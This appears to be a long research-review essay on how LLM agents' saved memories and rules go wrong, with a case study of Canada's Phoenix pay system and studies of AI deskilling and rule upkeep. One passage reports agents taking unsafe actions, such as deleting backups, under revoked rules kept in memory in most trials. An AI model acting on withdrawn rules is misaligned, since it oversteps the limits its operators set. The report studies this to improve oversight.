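*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested three agents that save their own work and later use it as an example. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one predicted the path a car should take, and one identified attacks on networks of connected devices. Each started with 100 or 180 saved examples and worked through at least 1,200 tasks. The table shows their success rates under four rules for saving results.

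| What the agent saves | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every result | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Results that pass a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Saving everything was worse than saving nothing new in all three cases, though only by a quarter of a point for network attacks. The last row represents a careful human reviewer, and few companies could afford to pay one to check every result.

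The more a new task resembled a saved one, the more the agent's output resembled the saved output. This helps when the saved output is right. To measure the harm from wrong outputs, the researchers reran the driving tasks using the same retrieved examples, but with correct answers in place of the agent's own. When the agent saved everything, or everything a model approved, the original version fell further and further behind the corrected one. With the strict check, it caught up. Mistakes in memory were therefore leading to new mistakes, which went back into memory.

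### When bad luck becomes a rule

*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested superstitious learning directly. In 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales records, an agent could use either of two tools, and a log showed that one was more reliable. In a sample task, the better tool had worked in 202 of 240 runs and the other in 145 of 240. One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate only from 84.2 to 83.8 percent, so it should not change the agent's choice.

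Nakayashiki scripted an earlier run in which the agent chose the better tool, but the tool failed with a temporary error. A model wrote a lesson from this run, following instructions adapted from ReasoningBank, a published memory system. A new session of the same model then received the log, news of the failure and the lesson, and named the tool it would try first next time.

Across 11 models, the new session picked the worse tool 11.6 percent of the time when it received the lesson and 0.4 percent of the time when it received an irrelevant note instead. It was told about the failure in both cases. The lesson had this effect only alongside the report of failure. When Nakayashiki reported that the earlier run had succeeded, sessions given the same lesson picked the worse tool 0.2 percent of the time.

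With the lesson, Qwen 3.8 Max picked the worse tool 39.1 percent of the time and DeepSeek V4 Pro 27.7 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Claude Opus 5.5 noted in one lesson that the better tool could be expected to fail in about one run in eight anyway.

The lesson's effect was about 4 percentage points in the half of the tasks where the log included a statement that failures were independent of each other, and about 18 points in the other half. Some of the switches in that other half were defensible, because without the statement a recent failure could be a sign that the tool had broken.

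The lessons could also look sensible. A human reviewer would probably have approved one that Qwen 3.8 Max wrote, which was to try the other backup tool in the same run if the first one failed. In the new session, the agent applied this advice to a fresh run and started with the worse tool.

A lucky success with the worse tool had almost no effect on later choices. The new session picked that tool 0.4 percent of the time when given the resulting lesson and 0.3 percent when given an irrelevant note. The unsigned order may still do harm, because Nakayashiki's models had a long log showing that the other tool was better, while the purchasing agent has no such record of what happens to unsigned orders.

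Nakayashiki suggests that the writing instructions may also contribute to the difference, but did not test this separately. After a failure, ReasoningBank prompts the model to explain why the attempt failed, which assumes that the agent did something wrong. Adding a note to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand lowered the rate of wrong choices from 11.6 to 7.5 percent. A neutral instruction for both successes and failures, with the option of saying that nothing needs to change, lowered it to 3.1 percent. Every failure in these tests was bad luck, so it is unknown whether agents with the new instructions would still learn from a failure caused by a broken tool.

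### Errors that outlive the lesson

A wrong lesson can also lead to new wrong lessons. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction. An agent follows the lesson, the system records what it did, and a model later writes another lesson from that record. Deleting the original lesson leaves the record and the newer lesson in place. If someone deleted the purchasing agent's note about signatures, the agent's unsigned orders would still count as successes, and a later summary of how to place orders could bring the rule back.

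Wang and colleagues break the risk into three parts:

chance of saving a flawed descendant = q × α × η

Here q is the chance that a new lesson draws on work the agent did with a flawed lesson in its context. α is the chance that the new lesson is then flawed too, and η is the chance that the system saves it. If these were 50, 40 and 90 percent, 18 percent of new lessons would inherit a flaw and be saved. A system that never saves lessons avoids this risk, although old mistakes can still influence it through the records.

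The researchers built such a system. It keeps records of past attempts, writes guidance from them when a task calls for it, and throws the guidance away afterward. They tested it with three models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. After ten rounds of practice, it succeeded on 59.9 percent of new tasks on average. A system that stored only records succeeded on 53.5 percent, one that stored only lessons on 49.0 percent, and one that stored both on 49.3 percent.

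They also compared a version of their own system that saved the guidance with one that discarded it. Discarding it raised Llama 4 Scout's success on household tasks from 26.7 to 54.7 percent, but raised Qwen3-Coder-Next's only from 92.7 to 96.0 percent.

Saving lessons clearly hurt performance in these tests, but there is only weak evidence that it did so by passing on errors. The researchers flagged lessons that agents had used in less successful attempts. In most of the six settings they examined, descendants of flagged lessons were more likely to be flagged too. But if some tasks are harder than others, lessons about the harder tasks would tend to be flagged in both generations even if no error passed between them.

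### Memory that helps at first and then hurts

Song and colleagues studied what happens as a memory grows. GPT-5.6 Sol worked through a long series of programming tasks with either ReasoningBank or Agent Workflow Memory, which saves reusable procedures. At intervals, the researchers tested it on the first 50 tasks and on 50 it had never seen.

The memory systems ReasoningBank and Agent Workflow Memory both helped the agent at first, but with either one it eventually did worse than with no memory. After 400 tasks, ReasoningBank held 665 entries and Agent Workflow Memory held 270. With the better system, the agent scored 62 percent on the old tasks and 60 percent on the unseen ones.

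Hippo, the researchers' own system, scored 86 and 82 percent with only 83 entries. It has the agent attempt each task eight times, compares the attempts, and replaces older entries that conflict with what it learns. A version that only added entries scored 72 and 66 percent, so replacing old entries seems to account for more than half of Hippo's lead.

Misleading lessons may have caused the decline in the other systems, or useful entries may have become harder to find among hundreds of others. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also used a single series of tasks, and each test had 50 tasks, so each task counts for two percentage points.

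### Deletion and outside checks

Deleting bad entries requires knowing which ones are bad. Xiong and colleagues deleted a saved result if both of these conditions held:

f > n and (1/f) Σ Φₘ ≤ β

f is the number of times the agent has retrieved the result, and n is the minimum number of uses before the system judges it. Φₘ scores the attempt in which the agent used the result for the mth time, and β is the lowest acceptable average.

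When the scores came from comparison with correct answers, deleting examples helped all three agents. Success at identifying network attacks, for instance, rose from 63.3 to 67.7 percent. When a language model supplied the scores, deletion lowered success on that task from 60.7 to 53.1 percent. Deletion is also a way of learning from outcomes, so a poor judge can make the system delete good examples.

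Rewriting memory entries can be worse than leaving them alone. On web tasks, a version of Hippo that repeatedly edited and merged its entries scored 54.6 percent, compared with 64.2 percent for the agent without memory. Adding and deleting whole entries instead raised the score to 72.9 percent. Repeated rewriting may remove the conditions under which a lesson applies, much as memory systems that summarize documents lose details.

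Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 review each lesson before it was saved. On shopping tasks, this raised the success rate of a lesson-only memory from 38.7 to 46.0 percent. But when they added the approved lessons to the system that normally discards its guidance, its success rate fell from 56.0 to 44.0 percent. Another model's approval was therefore not enough to make lessons worth keeping.

A better check uses information the agent didn't have. On web tasks, Hippo's reviewing model could see the correct answers. Companies rarely have those in advance, but they may have something similar, such as an auditor who compares the unsigned order with the purchasing policy.

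### Lessons linked to their evidence

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes WikiTrace, which preserves the history that Levitt and March said routines leave out. WikiTrace links each lesson to a short account of the attempt behind it and to the full record. The agent receives all the lessons at the start of a task and is instructed to open the sources when a lesson lacks detail, comes from a failed attempt or conflicts with another lesson.

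The researchers measured help and harm separately:

Gain = P(success with memory | failure without memory)

Regression = P(failure with memory | success without memory)

The result without memory is the majority outcome of three attempts. Some of an agent's results change between runs even when nothing else does, so the researchers also reran the agent without memory.

| | Regression | Gain above the rerun | Average score |
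|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun without memory | 9.7% | – | 79.5* |
| Lessons alone | 6.5% | 27 points | 87.0 |
| Lessons with links (WikiTrace) | 4.5% | 35 points | 90.2 |

*Average of the original three attempts.

Most of the improvement in the average score came from the lessons, and the links added 3.2 points. WikiTrace cost 17 percent more per task than lessons alone. Three existing memory systems gained only 7 to 14 points over the rerun, and their regression was similar to the rerun's or higher.

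Lee and colleagues also examined 355 cases in which the agent failed with memory on a task it had solved three times without it. A model traced 184 of these failures to a lesson or other memory item that the agent had followed. In 70 of these, the item was wrong. In the rest, the agent used a valid item in the wrong situation, misused it or overlooked a better one. Wrong items and items used in the wrong situation caused 26 failures with lessons alone and 13 with WikiTrace.

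A link lets an agent check a lesson against its source, but the agent still has to open it. In the three simulated text environments, the agent opened a source in 22 percent of its attempts at easy tasks and 44 percent at hard ones. The source can also mislead. The rule about signatures would link to an order that went through without trouble, which looks like support for the rule unless the agent asks who checked the order.

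Lee and colleagues avoided part of this problem because their lessons all came from attempts made without memory, so no earlier lesson could have distorted the records. This may be why saved lessons helped in their tests but hurt in Wang and colleagues' ten rounds. The models and most of the tasks also differed, so the comparison can't confirm this explanation.

### Four simulated companies

Ghosh (2026), in *Frontier Autolab*, came closer to Levitt and March's subject by having language models run four simulated companies from 1990 to 2040. In each of nine periods, models playing executives and department staff chose a business, and a judge, played by the same model, scored the choice. For periods before the present, the judge compared the choice with what really happened. The judge then added lessons to a "Playbook" that the company had to consult in later periods.

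Three companies collected lessons mainly about markets, technology and buyers, and changed their business at every opportunity. The fourth collected only lessons about testing procedure, such as finding a paying customer and deciding in advance when to stop. It changed its business at three of eight opportunities, each time extending the same method. In fifty simulated years it ran one small trial after another and never built a product. This looks like a competency trap. Yet the judge gave this company the highest average score for the historical periods, partly because the scoring rewarded caution about using hindsight.

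Four runs are weak evidence about the cause. Only one company behaved differently. Its memory set it apart, but so did a separate critic that kept its own context throughout and demanded numerical conditions for every project. The critic could have produced both the cautious lessons and the cautious strategy. The agents in the later runs had probably also seen records of the first one. Ghosh proposes five to ten runs for each setup, including some without the Playbook and some without the critic.

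### One lesson for every copy

Wrong lessons often spread slowly through a firm. Some employees never hear the new rule and others ignore it, and their results can show that it was a mistake. If 200 copies of an agent share one memory, a lesson from a single unlucky attempt is available to all of them at once. If the lesson is to avoid a tool, there may be no copy still using it to discover that it works. None of these experiments tested many copies with a shared memory, so we don't know how often this happens.

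Copies can also correct mistakes faster than employees, because together they produce far more evidence. One failure looks minor in a shared log of 240 runs, so a company should let its agents share results as well as the lessons they draw from them. It could also withhold a new lesson from half of the copies and compare the two groups, whereas it can't make half of its staff forget a rule. If one tool works 85 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, 100 attempts in each group would almost certainly reveal the difference.

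A company can also read and edit an agent's memory directly, whereas nobody can list everything a purchasing department believes. An administrator can search the agent's notes for "signature" and delete the wrong one. To find the lessons that came from that note, the administrator would need a record of which notes the agent had in its context during each attempt, like the one Wang and colleagues kept for their analysis.

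People reading the notes will miss some errors, because advice like Qwen's about backup tools sounds reasonable. It helps to know how many attempts a lesson is based on and who judged them successful. The rule about signatures is based on two orders, and only the supplier approved them.

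## Losing the people who can catch errors: Canada's Phoenix pay system

To check an agent's work, someone has to know the job well enough to recognize a wrong result. Canada's federal government had about 2,000 pay advisers who knew its payroll that well. They processed pay, answered employees' questions and corrected errors. By early 2016 the government had eliminated about 1,200 of their positions and replaced them with 460 advisers and 90 support staff at a new center in Miramichi, New Brunswick. It then launched Phoenix, a payroll system that was supposed to let the smaller staff do the same work.

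The Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017) describes the result. By June 2017, 16 months after the launch, the center had 494,500 unprocessed pay requests. Uncorrected pay errors across the government totaled more than C$520 million.

The center served 46 departments and agencies, which employed about 70 percent of federal staff. The other 55 kept their own advisers, about 800 in all, but also switched to Phoenix. The whole project cost C$310 million, and the government expected it to save C$70 million a year, mainly because it would need fewer advisers.

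### What the advisers knew

Federal pay followed more than 80,000 rules from over 105 collective agreements and other contracts. The payroll system that Phoenix replaced was 40 years old, and advisers did much of the work by hand.

Many of the rules were hard to automate. Phoenix could not automatically process the complex shift rules for nurses, prison officers and Coast Guard crews. Employees who temporarily filled a superior's job were entitled to "acting pay", which accounted for about a quarter of the outstanding requests. Phoenix had no function for late acting-pay requests until March 2017, and 40 percent of acting-pay requests still needed some manual work because so many situations could arise.

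An adviser who had spent years in one department would know its agreements and would probably notice if a prison officer's night shifts were paid at the day rate. The audits did not measure how often advisers caught such errors, but correcting them was part of the job.

Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge of the project, made little use of this knowledge. According to the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), the department never gave other departments a complete list of Phoenix's functions or a chance to confirm that the system met their needs. Many of the advisers at the Miramichi center were new to the work because many experienced advisers did not move there.

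After the launch, advisers told the auditors that they could not predict how Phoenix would process a request. They often had to re-enter requests without knowing why Phoenix had rejected them. An adviser who doesn't know what result to expect is unlikely to notice a wrong one.

### A launch without a full test

In 2012 IBM, the main contractor, estimated that Phoenix would cost C$274 million to build and launch, but the approved budget was C$155 million. The executives running the project removed or postponed more than 100 functions, including the processing of retroactive pay, instead of asking for more money.

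The auditors checked 111 of the 984 functions that Phoenix was supposed to have at launch, and 30 were missing. Of the other 81, 20 percent had failed a test, and nobody had retested them. The department never tested the system as a whole. In June 2015, the executives canceled a planned trial with one department because Phoenix had major defects and rescheduling would have delayed the launch.

Gartner, a consulting firm, recommended starting with a few departments that had simpler pay. It also advised running the old and new systems side by side, which would have let staff compare their results. The executives launched Phoenix without considering this advice.

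The staff cuts made it harder to postpone the launch. In January 2016 the department told senior officials that Phoenix had more than 100 unresolved defects, but that staff could work around them manually. These workarounds added work for a center with far fewer advisers than the departments used to have. The department also warned that a delay was risky, partly because it lacked the advisers to keep the old system running.

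### How much the lost staff mattered

The government moved advisers' work to Miramichi before it introduced Phoenix, so the period in between gives some evidence about the effect of the staff changes alone. The table shows how many employees' files each adviser could handle. The center would eventually be responsible for 184,000 employees' files.

| | Files per adviser | Total for 460 advisers |
|---|---|---|
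| Departments' own advisers, before the move | 184 | 84,640 |
| Plan for the center with the old system | 200 | 92,000 |
| Center's actual capacity with the old system, July 2015 | 150 | 69,000 |
| Plan for the center with Phoenix | 400 | 184,000 |

Productivity fell by 18 percent while the center still used the old software. The Auditor General of Canada attributed the center's low capacity largely to a lack of training and experience. But even if the 460 advisers had been as productive as the old ones, they could have handled less than half of the files. The plan depended on Phoenix more than doubling each adviser's output, so the size of the staff cut mattered more than the new advisers' inexperience. These figures measure only the volume of work, and inexperienced advisers may also have made more mistakes.

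The backlog followed a similar pattern, growing before Phoenix launched but much more afterward. It rose from about 41,800 requests in January 2015 to 95,600 a year later, before the launch, though part of this increase came from departments still moving their files to the center. It then reached 206,200 by the end of April 2016 and 494,500 by June 2017.

Backlog figures for the 55 departments that kept their advisers would be a useful comparison, but the auditors had none. They examined two of these departments, and both had significant difficulty giving Phoenix timely and accurate information, so keeping advisers was evidently not enough to avoid trouble.

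The Auditor General called the project "an incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight". Ten years after the launch, the department's deputy minister, Arianne Reza, more narrowly blamed the decision to centralize the staff and replace the software at the same time when she spoke to a parliamentary committee. The two explanations are compatible. Bad software produced many of the errors, managers launched it despite clear warnings, and the staff cuts left too few people to deal with the consequences.

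The department also took four months to recognize that the problems were serious and about another year to understand them better. At first it blamed many of the errors on people who did not know how to enter data. It decided that it had to analyze all of the roughly 200 custom programs it had added to Phoenix, but by June 2017 it had analyzed six. Experienced pay advisers could not have done that analysis alone, but they might have identified which kinds of pay were going wrong. The department kept no copies of the requests it rejected, so other departments had little to learn from.

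### The cost of rebuilding

By mid-2017, the government had added or expected to add nearly 1,400 people to deal with the errors, more than the 1,200 positions it had cut. It expected to spend C$540 million over three years to fix the pay problems.

The cost has since grown to more than C$5 billion, according to a senior official quoted in CFJC Today's *Top public servants unanimously opposed 'big bang' pay switchover for public service* (2025). The Government of Canada's *Phoenix pay system expenditures, 2024–25 ($ millions)* lists spending of C$937.5 million for that year, of which about C$166 million was for regular pay work. A preliminary estimate puts the cost of a replacement system, Dayforce, at more than C$4.2 billion, not including what departments will spend to switch to it.

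The backlog is shrinking. On March 25, 2026, 206,000 transactions were waiting at the center, according to *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026), a Public Services and Procurement Canada briefing for the committee. Of these, 74,000 were still within the normal processing time and 92,000 were more than a year old.

The department's figures tend to look better than the auditors'. The Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026) reports 233,653 late transactions on September 30, 2025. The department had counted 186,000 six days earlier. The auditors included some transactions and waiting time that the department leaves out.

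The department reports that pay was 98.4 percent accurate in 2025, while the auditors found that 29 percent of employees had an error in their basic or acting pay in the 2024–25 fiscal year. These figures can both be right, because a small error rate in each pay period can affect many employees over a year. If 1.6 percent of employees get the wrong pay every two weeks, and the errors fall at random, about 34 percent will have at least one error over 26 pay periods.

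### AI on the backlog

Public Services and Procurement Canada began piloting an AI assistant at the pay center in 2024. The department's *GC HR and Pay* (2024) says the assistant helps advisers find and correct inconsistent pay data, answers their questions, refers them to documents and does calculations. The department calls it an advisory tool that keeps "a human in the loop".

The government has since made its plans for the assistant more ambitious. According to the Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025), the assistant is meant to automate new, simple cases so that advisers can work on complex ones. The target was to support 160,000 transactions by June 2026. Since April 2025, the developers had built 14.38 percent of that capacity, enough for about 23,000 transactions. Advisers and other specialists were testing the new functions, but the government's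 description doesn't specify which automated cases a person must approve before payment.

Press coverage gave a different impression of the assistant's job. The Hill Times' *PSPC using an AI bot named ‘Ava’ to help clear Phoenix pay* reports that the assistant would clear 160,000 cases from the existing backlog in 15 months. Old cases, which can involve several years of corrections, are much harder than simple new ones. The newspaper also reports that pay advisers had spent a year training the assistant, so it depends on the kind of knowledge the government cut in 2016.

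There is little public evidence of how well the assistant works. The May 2026 briefing gives no accuracy rate for it and no count of the cases it has handled. The briefing does show that the center processed 28 percent of its transactions through automation of any kind in the month to April 23, 2025, and 24 percent in the month to March 25, 2026. These figures show no shift toward automation, though the assistant's work may count as manual if it mostly helps advisers with cases they complete themselves.

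Transactions more than a year old fell from 161,000 to 92,000 over the same period. A large staff helped, and the assistant may have too. Canadian HR Reporter's *Feds extend 800 term contracts to brace for wave of public service* reports that the department extended the contracts of 750 to 800 temporary workers, mainly advisers, until the end of December 2026. If the department lets them go before it knows how accurate the assistant is, it will repeat part of its earlier mistake.

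The government is being more careful with Dayforce. In November 2025 it began comparing the pay that Dayforce and Phoenix calculate for the same employees, according to a later edition of the Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025). This resembles the side-by-side test that Gartner recommended in 2016. But Phoenix makes mistakes too, so when the two amounts differ, someone who knows the pay rules has to work out which is right.

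### Whether using AI weakens the people who check it

The Phoenix advisers left because their positions disappeared. An organization could also lose expertise while keeping its staff, if people who rely on AI stop learning the work or get out of practice.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested the effect on learning. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who knew the programming language Python but not Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. Each engineer used Trio to build two features. The researchers randomly gave some of them an AI assistant that could see their code and write a correct solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

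Engineers who had the assistant scored 50 percent on average, compared with 67 percent for those without it. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes faster, but that difference was not statistically significant. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a reviewer needs most. Engineers without the assistant ran into more errors while they worked, and fixing them was probably good practice.

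The effect varied with how people used the assistant. Those who let it do most of the work averaged less than 40 percent on the quiz, while those who asked it for explanations or asked conceptual questions averaged at least 65 percent. But these groups were small and the engineers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones might have learned more anyway. The quiz also came right after a short task, so the experiment can't show what people would know after months of using AI at work.

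Experienced people may lose skills too. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centers in Poland who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In the three months before the centers introduced AI that highlights possible growths, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations. In the three months afterward, they found at least one in 22.4 percent of the 648 examinations they did without the AI.

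That drop is large enough to matter to patients, but AI may not explain all of it. The number of examinations rose considerably between the two periods the study compared. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations in the second period, a lower rate than without it in the first. Unless the AI made doctors worse even while they were using it, something else had probably changed, such as their workload or the mix of patients.

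### When AI helps beginners

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) found that AI can help people learn. It followed more than 5,000 customer support workers as their company introduced an assistant that suggests replies during chats. With the assistant, workers solved about 15 percent more problems per hour on average, and beginners improved by much more. Workers with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't.

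Some of this improvement lasted during software outages, when workers who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than before they had it. They had apparently learned from its suggestions, which drew on the habits of the company's best workers.

Differences between the settings may explain the opposite results. A support worker reads each suggestion, decides whether to use it, and soon sees how the customer responds. An engineer who asks for a finished program can submit it without understanding it. The studies also measured different abilities, and people can solve problems faster without getting better at noticing wrong suggestions. The most experienced support workers did slightly lower-quality work after they got the assistant.

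An assistant that takes over simple pay cases, as the Canadian government plans, could therefore either help or hinder new advisers' learning. They might learn faster if it shows them which rule applies and why. But if it completes the simple cases without them, they will start with the difficult ones and have had less practice at recognizing normal pay.

### A model of knowledge collapse

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, use a mathematical model to study how relying on AI advice could affect a whole community. In the model, a good decision requires both shared general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case, and each makes the other more useful.

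In the model, people who make the effort to learn about their own case also add a little to general knowledge. For example, a pay adviser working out what a nurse is owed may discover how an unclear rule works and tell colleagues. People decide how much effort to make based on their own benefit, ignoring what others would gain. AI that gives accurate advice about each case gives them less reason to make the effort, so the nurse still gets the right pay but nobody learns how the rule works.

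General knowledge also makes effort more worthwhile, so losing some of it can reduce effort and lead to further losses. In a much simpler example with invented numbers, a profession loses 10 percent of its knowledge each year and its members add 10 units, which keeps the total at 100. If AI halves what they add, the total falls toward 50 and levels off. But if members instead add 10 percent of the profession's existing knowledge each year, and AI cuts that to 5 percent, the total shrinks by 5 percent every year and never levels off.

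In the full model, general knowledge can disappear entirely if the AI's advice is accurate enough and people readily reduce their effort in response. So beyond some point, more accurate advice can leave people worse off in the long run. Better ways of collecting and sharing what people learn always help.

Such a collapse is possible under the model's assumptions, but the model doesn't show that any profession is close to one. Its most questionable assumption, when applied to a company, is that new general knowledge comes only from people's own learning. An agent that works out an unclear pay rule could save the explanation for everyone, although it could also save a wrong one. Employers can also pay people to learn things that benefit their colleagues, while individuals in the model have no reason to learn for others' benefit.

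### Keeping reviewers able to review

A pay center could have new advisers work out some of the simple cases themselves before seeing the assistant's answer. This would take time, but it would give the advisers practice and the center an independent result to compare with the assistant's. Shen and Tamkin's results suggest that advisers would also learn more by asking for explanations than by accepting finished answers.

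The center could also test whether its reviewers still catch errors by occasionally giving them cases with known mistakes, then removing those cases before any money goes out. If an assistant is right 99 percent of the time, an adviser who approves 50 cases a day will see a real mistake about once every two days, and a missed one may go unnoticed for months. With planted mistakes, the center would learn much sooner whether advisers are reading the cases or just approving them. Adding a second reviewer, as Amazon did after its outages, helps only if at least one of the two can still recognize a wrong result.

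## Keeping the record reliable: owners, expiry rules and logs

Even an expert reviewer can approve a wrong result if the rule on the screen is outdated, so an organization needs current rules as well as expert reviewers. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution*, a July 2026 paper by researchers at the software company SAP Signavio, proposes a way to maintain the rules used by agents that carry out business processes.

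### Splitting policies into single rules

One of their examples is an agent that checks invoices against purchase orders. An operating procedure allows price differences below €250 for preferred suppliers. A separate policy sends any difference involving medical equipment to the compliance department, and a help article explains who is responsible at one subsidiary. If every agent has its own copy of these rules, somebody has to find and update each copy when the €250 limit drops to €100.

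The researchers propose a single shared store of "process atoms", each containing one rule. This atom, slightly shortened, comes from a finance policy:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | Ensure that each purchase request has a cost center |
| Source | Finance Control Directive, Section 3 |
| Applies to | All purchase requests in the company |
| Action | Reject a request that has no valid cost center |
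| Purpose | Make every expense traceable to a responsible unit |

Software extracts candidate atoms from documents and tags each one with the department, process and type of record it concerns. A component called the Global Curator checks that each candidate has a clear scope and contains only one rule. It also looks for duplicates and conflicts among the existing atoms, then proposes what to add, change or remove. A human expert in the subject accepts, edits or rejects each proposal.

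When an agent starts a task, it sends the store a description of the case, such as the supplier, the amount and the subsidiary. The store filters the atoms by tag, then selects the relevant ones by similarity of meaning or with a language model. It needs the tags because rules for two subsidiaries can have almost the same wording.

### A test with eleven rules

The researchers wrote nine documents for an invented company, with 11 purchasing rules spread across five of them. An agent then handled ten employee requests, four times each. It had to create the purchase request correctly, or refuse if the employee's request broke a rule.

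| What the agent could use | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No company documents | 30% | 30% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 70% | 80% |
| Process atoms | 88% | 95% |

The atoms beat ordinary retrieval by six or seven attempts out of 40 per setup. Ordinary retrieval did badly on rules that apply to every purchase. For example, when an employee ordered notebooks without giving a cost center, the search did not return the cost-center rule, because the finance policy has little in common with a request for notebooks.

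A company could fix that failure more easily by putting its few universal rules in the agent's instruction file. The researchers left out a comparison in which the agent reads all the documents, because it would not work at the scale of a real company. But nine documents may well have fit in the agent's context, and the comparison would have shown how much of the gain came from the atoms.

The researchers acknowledge they have not shown that the method works with many overlapping policies, conflicting sources or old documentation. As far as the paper describes, the atoms in the test came straight from the extraction software, so the test did not evaluate human approval. The rules also stayed the same throughout the test.

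The three purchasing memos would be a harder test, because the store might no longer contain the $5,000 limit when the September memo restored it. An atom has a source but no field for the period when its rule applies. In Ahmed and colleagues' experiments, a stated end date helped models considerably.

### An owner, a review trigger and a deletion condition

A company can also record who is responsible for each rule, what should prompt a review, and when to delete it. The team removing Material UI could own the rule against using it, review that rule at each release, and delete it once the code no longer uses the library.

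*Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) recommends that the instruction file name its reviewers and say when to review it, which should be after an agent error, after a change to the project, and at regular intervals. In the paper's data, 48.2 percent of the changes to instructions for GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, were reactive, which suggests that outdated lines often cause trouble before anyone corrects them. The paper also warns against adding a rule after every agent error, because the instructions may not have caused it.

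An owner can leave or change jobs, so it is safer to assign the rule to a role and check that somebody fills it. A review won't happen if nobody notices the event meant to trigger it, and the study could not establish how often regular checks should happen.

Deleting a rule doesn't work if copies survive elsewhere. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested agents with revoked rules still in their memory. When nothing in the prompt prohibited the unsafe action, they took it in 81.0 percent of trials. An explicit prohibition reduced this to 12.9 percent, and most of the remaining cases came from a single scenario about deleting backups. An owner who removes a rule from the wiki therefore also has to remove it from agents' saved notes.

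### Fingerprints and drift warnings

Software can detect changes to a rule's source by storing a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the source's contents, and later comparing it with a newly calculated one. Any edit to the source will almost certainly change the fingerprint. If the two differ, someone needs to check whether the rule still matches the source.

A fingerprint can't distinguish a corrected spelling mistake from a new purchasing limit. It also misses documents that become outdated without changing. The June memo has the same words after September as before, so its fingerprint still matches. Fingerprints can help keep atoms, summaries and search indexes consistent with their sources, but they don't show whether the sources are still correct.

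Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends checking that the indexed version of a file matches the current one each time an agent retrieves something, because the file can change after the tool has indexed it. If the versions differ, the tool should withhold the old passage and either search the current files with a simpler method or report that it has nothing current. Jarmak cites a small experiment by Weng and colleagues in which two models received outdated code for 17 programming tasks. One model wrote code incompatible with the current version in 15 tasks and the other in 13. Neither did so when it received only current code.

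A drift detector looks for code that has changed while its documentation has not. *Codified Context* (Vasilopoulos, 2026) describes one from a multiplayer game with 108,000 lines of code, written by Claude Code under one person's direction. The project also had about 26,000 lines of instructions and specifications for agents.

At the start of each session, the detector compares recent changes to the project with a list that links each part of the game to its files. If the files for a part have changed but its specification hasn't, the detector adds a warning to the agent's context.

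Vasilopoulos reports that outdated specifications misled agents at least twice, but describes only one case in detail. In that case, a game's combat specification still mentioned old data fields after the game had moved to a new system, so the agent calculated damage the old way. The code looked correct, and the error appeared only in testing. Vasilopoulos found both errors in the session in which the agent made them.

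It is unclear whether the detector was already running when these failures happened, and Vasilopoulos gives no figures for how often its warnings are right. Many code changes don't affect the specification, so some warnings will be false alarms. An unrelated edit to the specification could presumably also prevent a needed warning.

### When a rule changes after the agent has read it

Checking a document at retrieval doesn't help if it changes a minute later. In an example from *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, the free-shipping threshold fell from $100 to $50 after the agent had read it, so its answer about a $60 order was wrong.

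The paper's remedy, Concord, records which file and lines each piece of the agent's context came from, along with the file's fingerprint. When the file changes, Concord finds the affected text in the context. If the change is small, it replaces the text. Otherwise, it removes the text and prompts the agent to reread the file. In the shop example, the agent would see $50 before it answered.

The researchers tested Concord on 40 questions. For each question, the agent read a file containing a false fact, and the researchers corrected the file immediately afterward. The table shows how many questions the agent answered correctly.

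| Help after the file changed | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| A warning that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| A required look at the exact changes | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Concord also used 46 percent fewer tokens than the method that made agents look at the changes. The warning often failed because the agent didn't reread the file. GLM 5.2 answered 17 of 18 questions correctly when it reread the file after a warning, but only 6 of 22 when it didn't. Vasilopoulos's drift detector may have the same weakness, since it too only adds a warning.

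The prototype detects only edits made with one particular tool, so it could miss a shop employee changing the threshold in another program. It also doesn't correct conclusions the agent has already drawn, so a line such as "charge shipping on the $60 order" would stay in the agent's plan.

*Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) proposes a system for dealing with such conclusions. It records which version of the rules each decision used and what would invalidate that decision. If somebody withdraws a rule, pending results based on it can't go ahead, and other agents must check that a result is valid before using it. The experiments covered only some of these situations.

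A new rule may also not have taken effect yet. In a case from *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of agents in companies, a notice dated October 9 lowers a supervisor's approval limit from $100,000 to $50,000, effective November 1. On October 19, the agent should still approve a payment of $86,400. A system that always uses the latest figure would wrongly refuse it.

### What a reviewer needs to see

Suppose an agent has prepared a $9,000 order in October and asks a reviewer to approve it. A short record could show how it applied the purchasing rule:

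| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Documents retrieved | The March, June and September memos |
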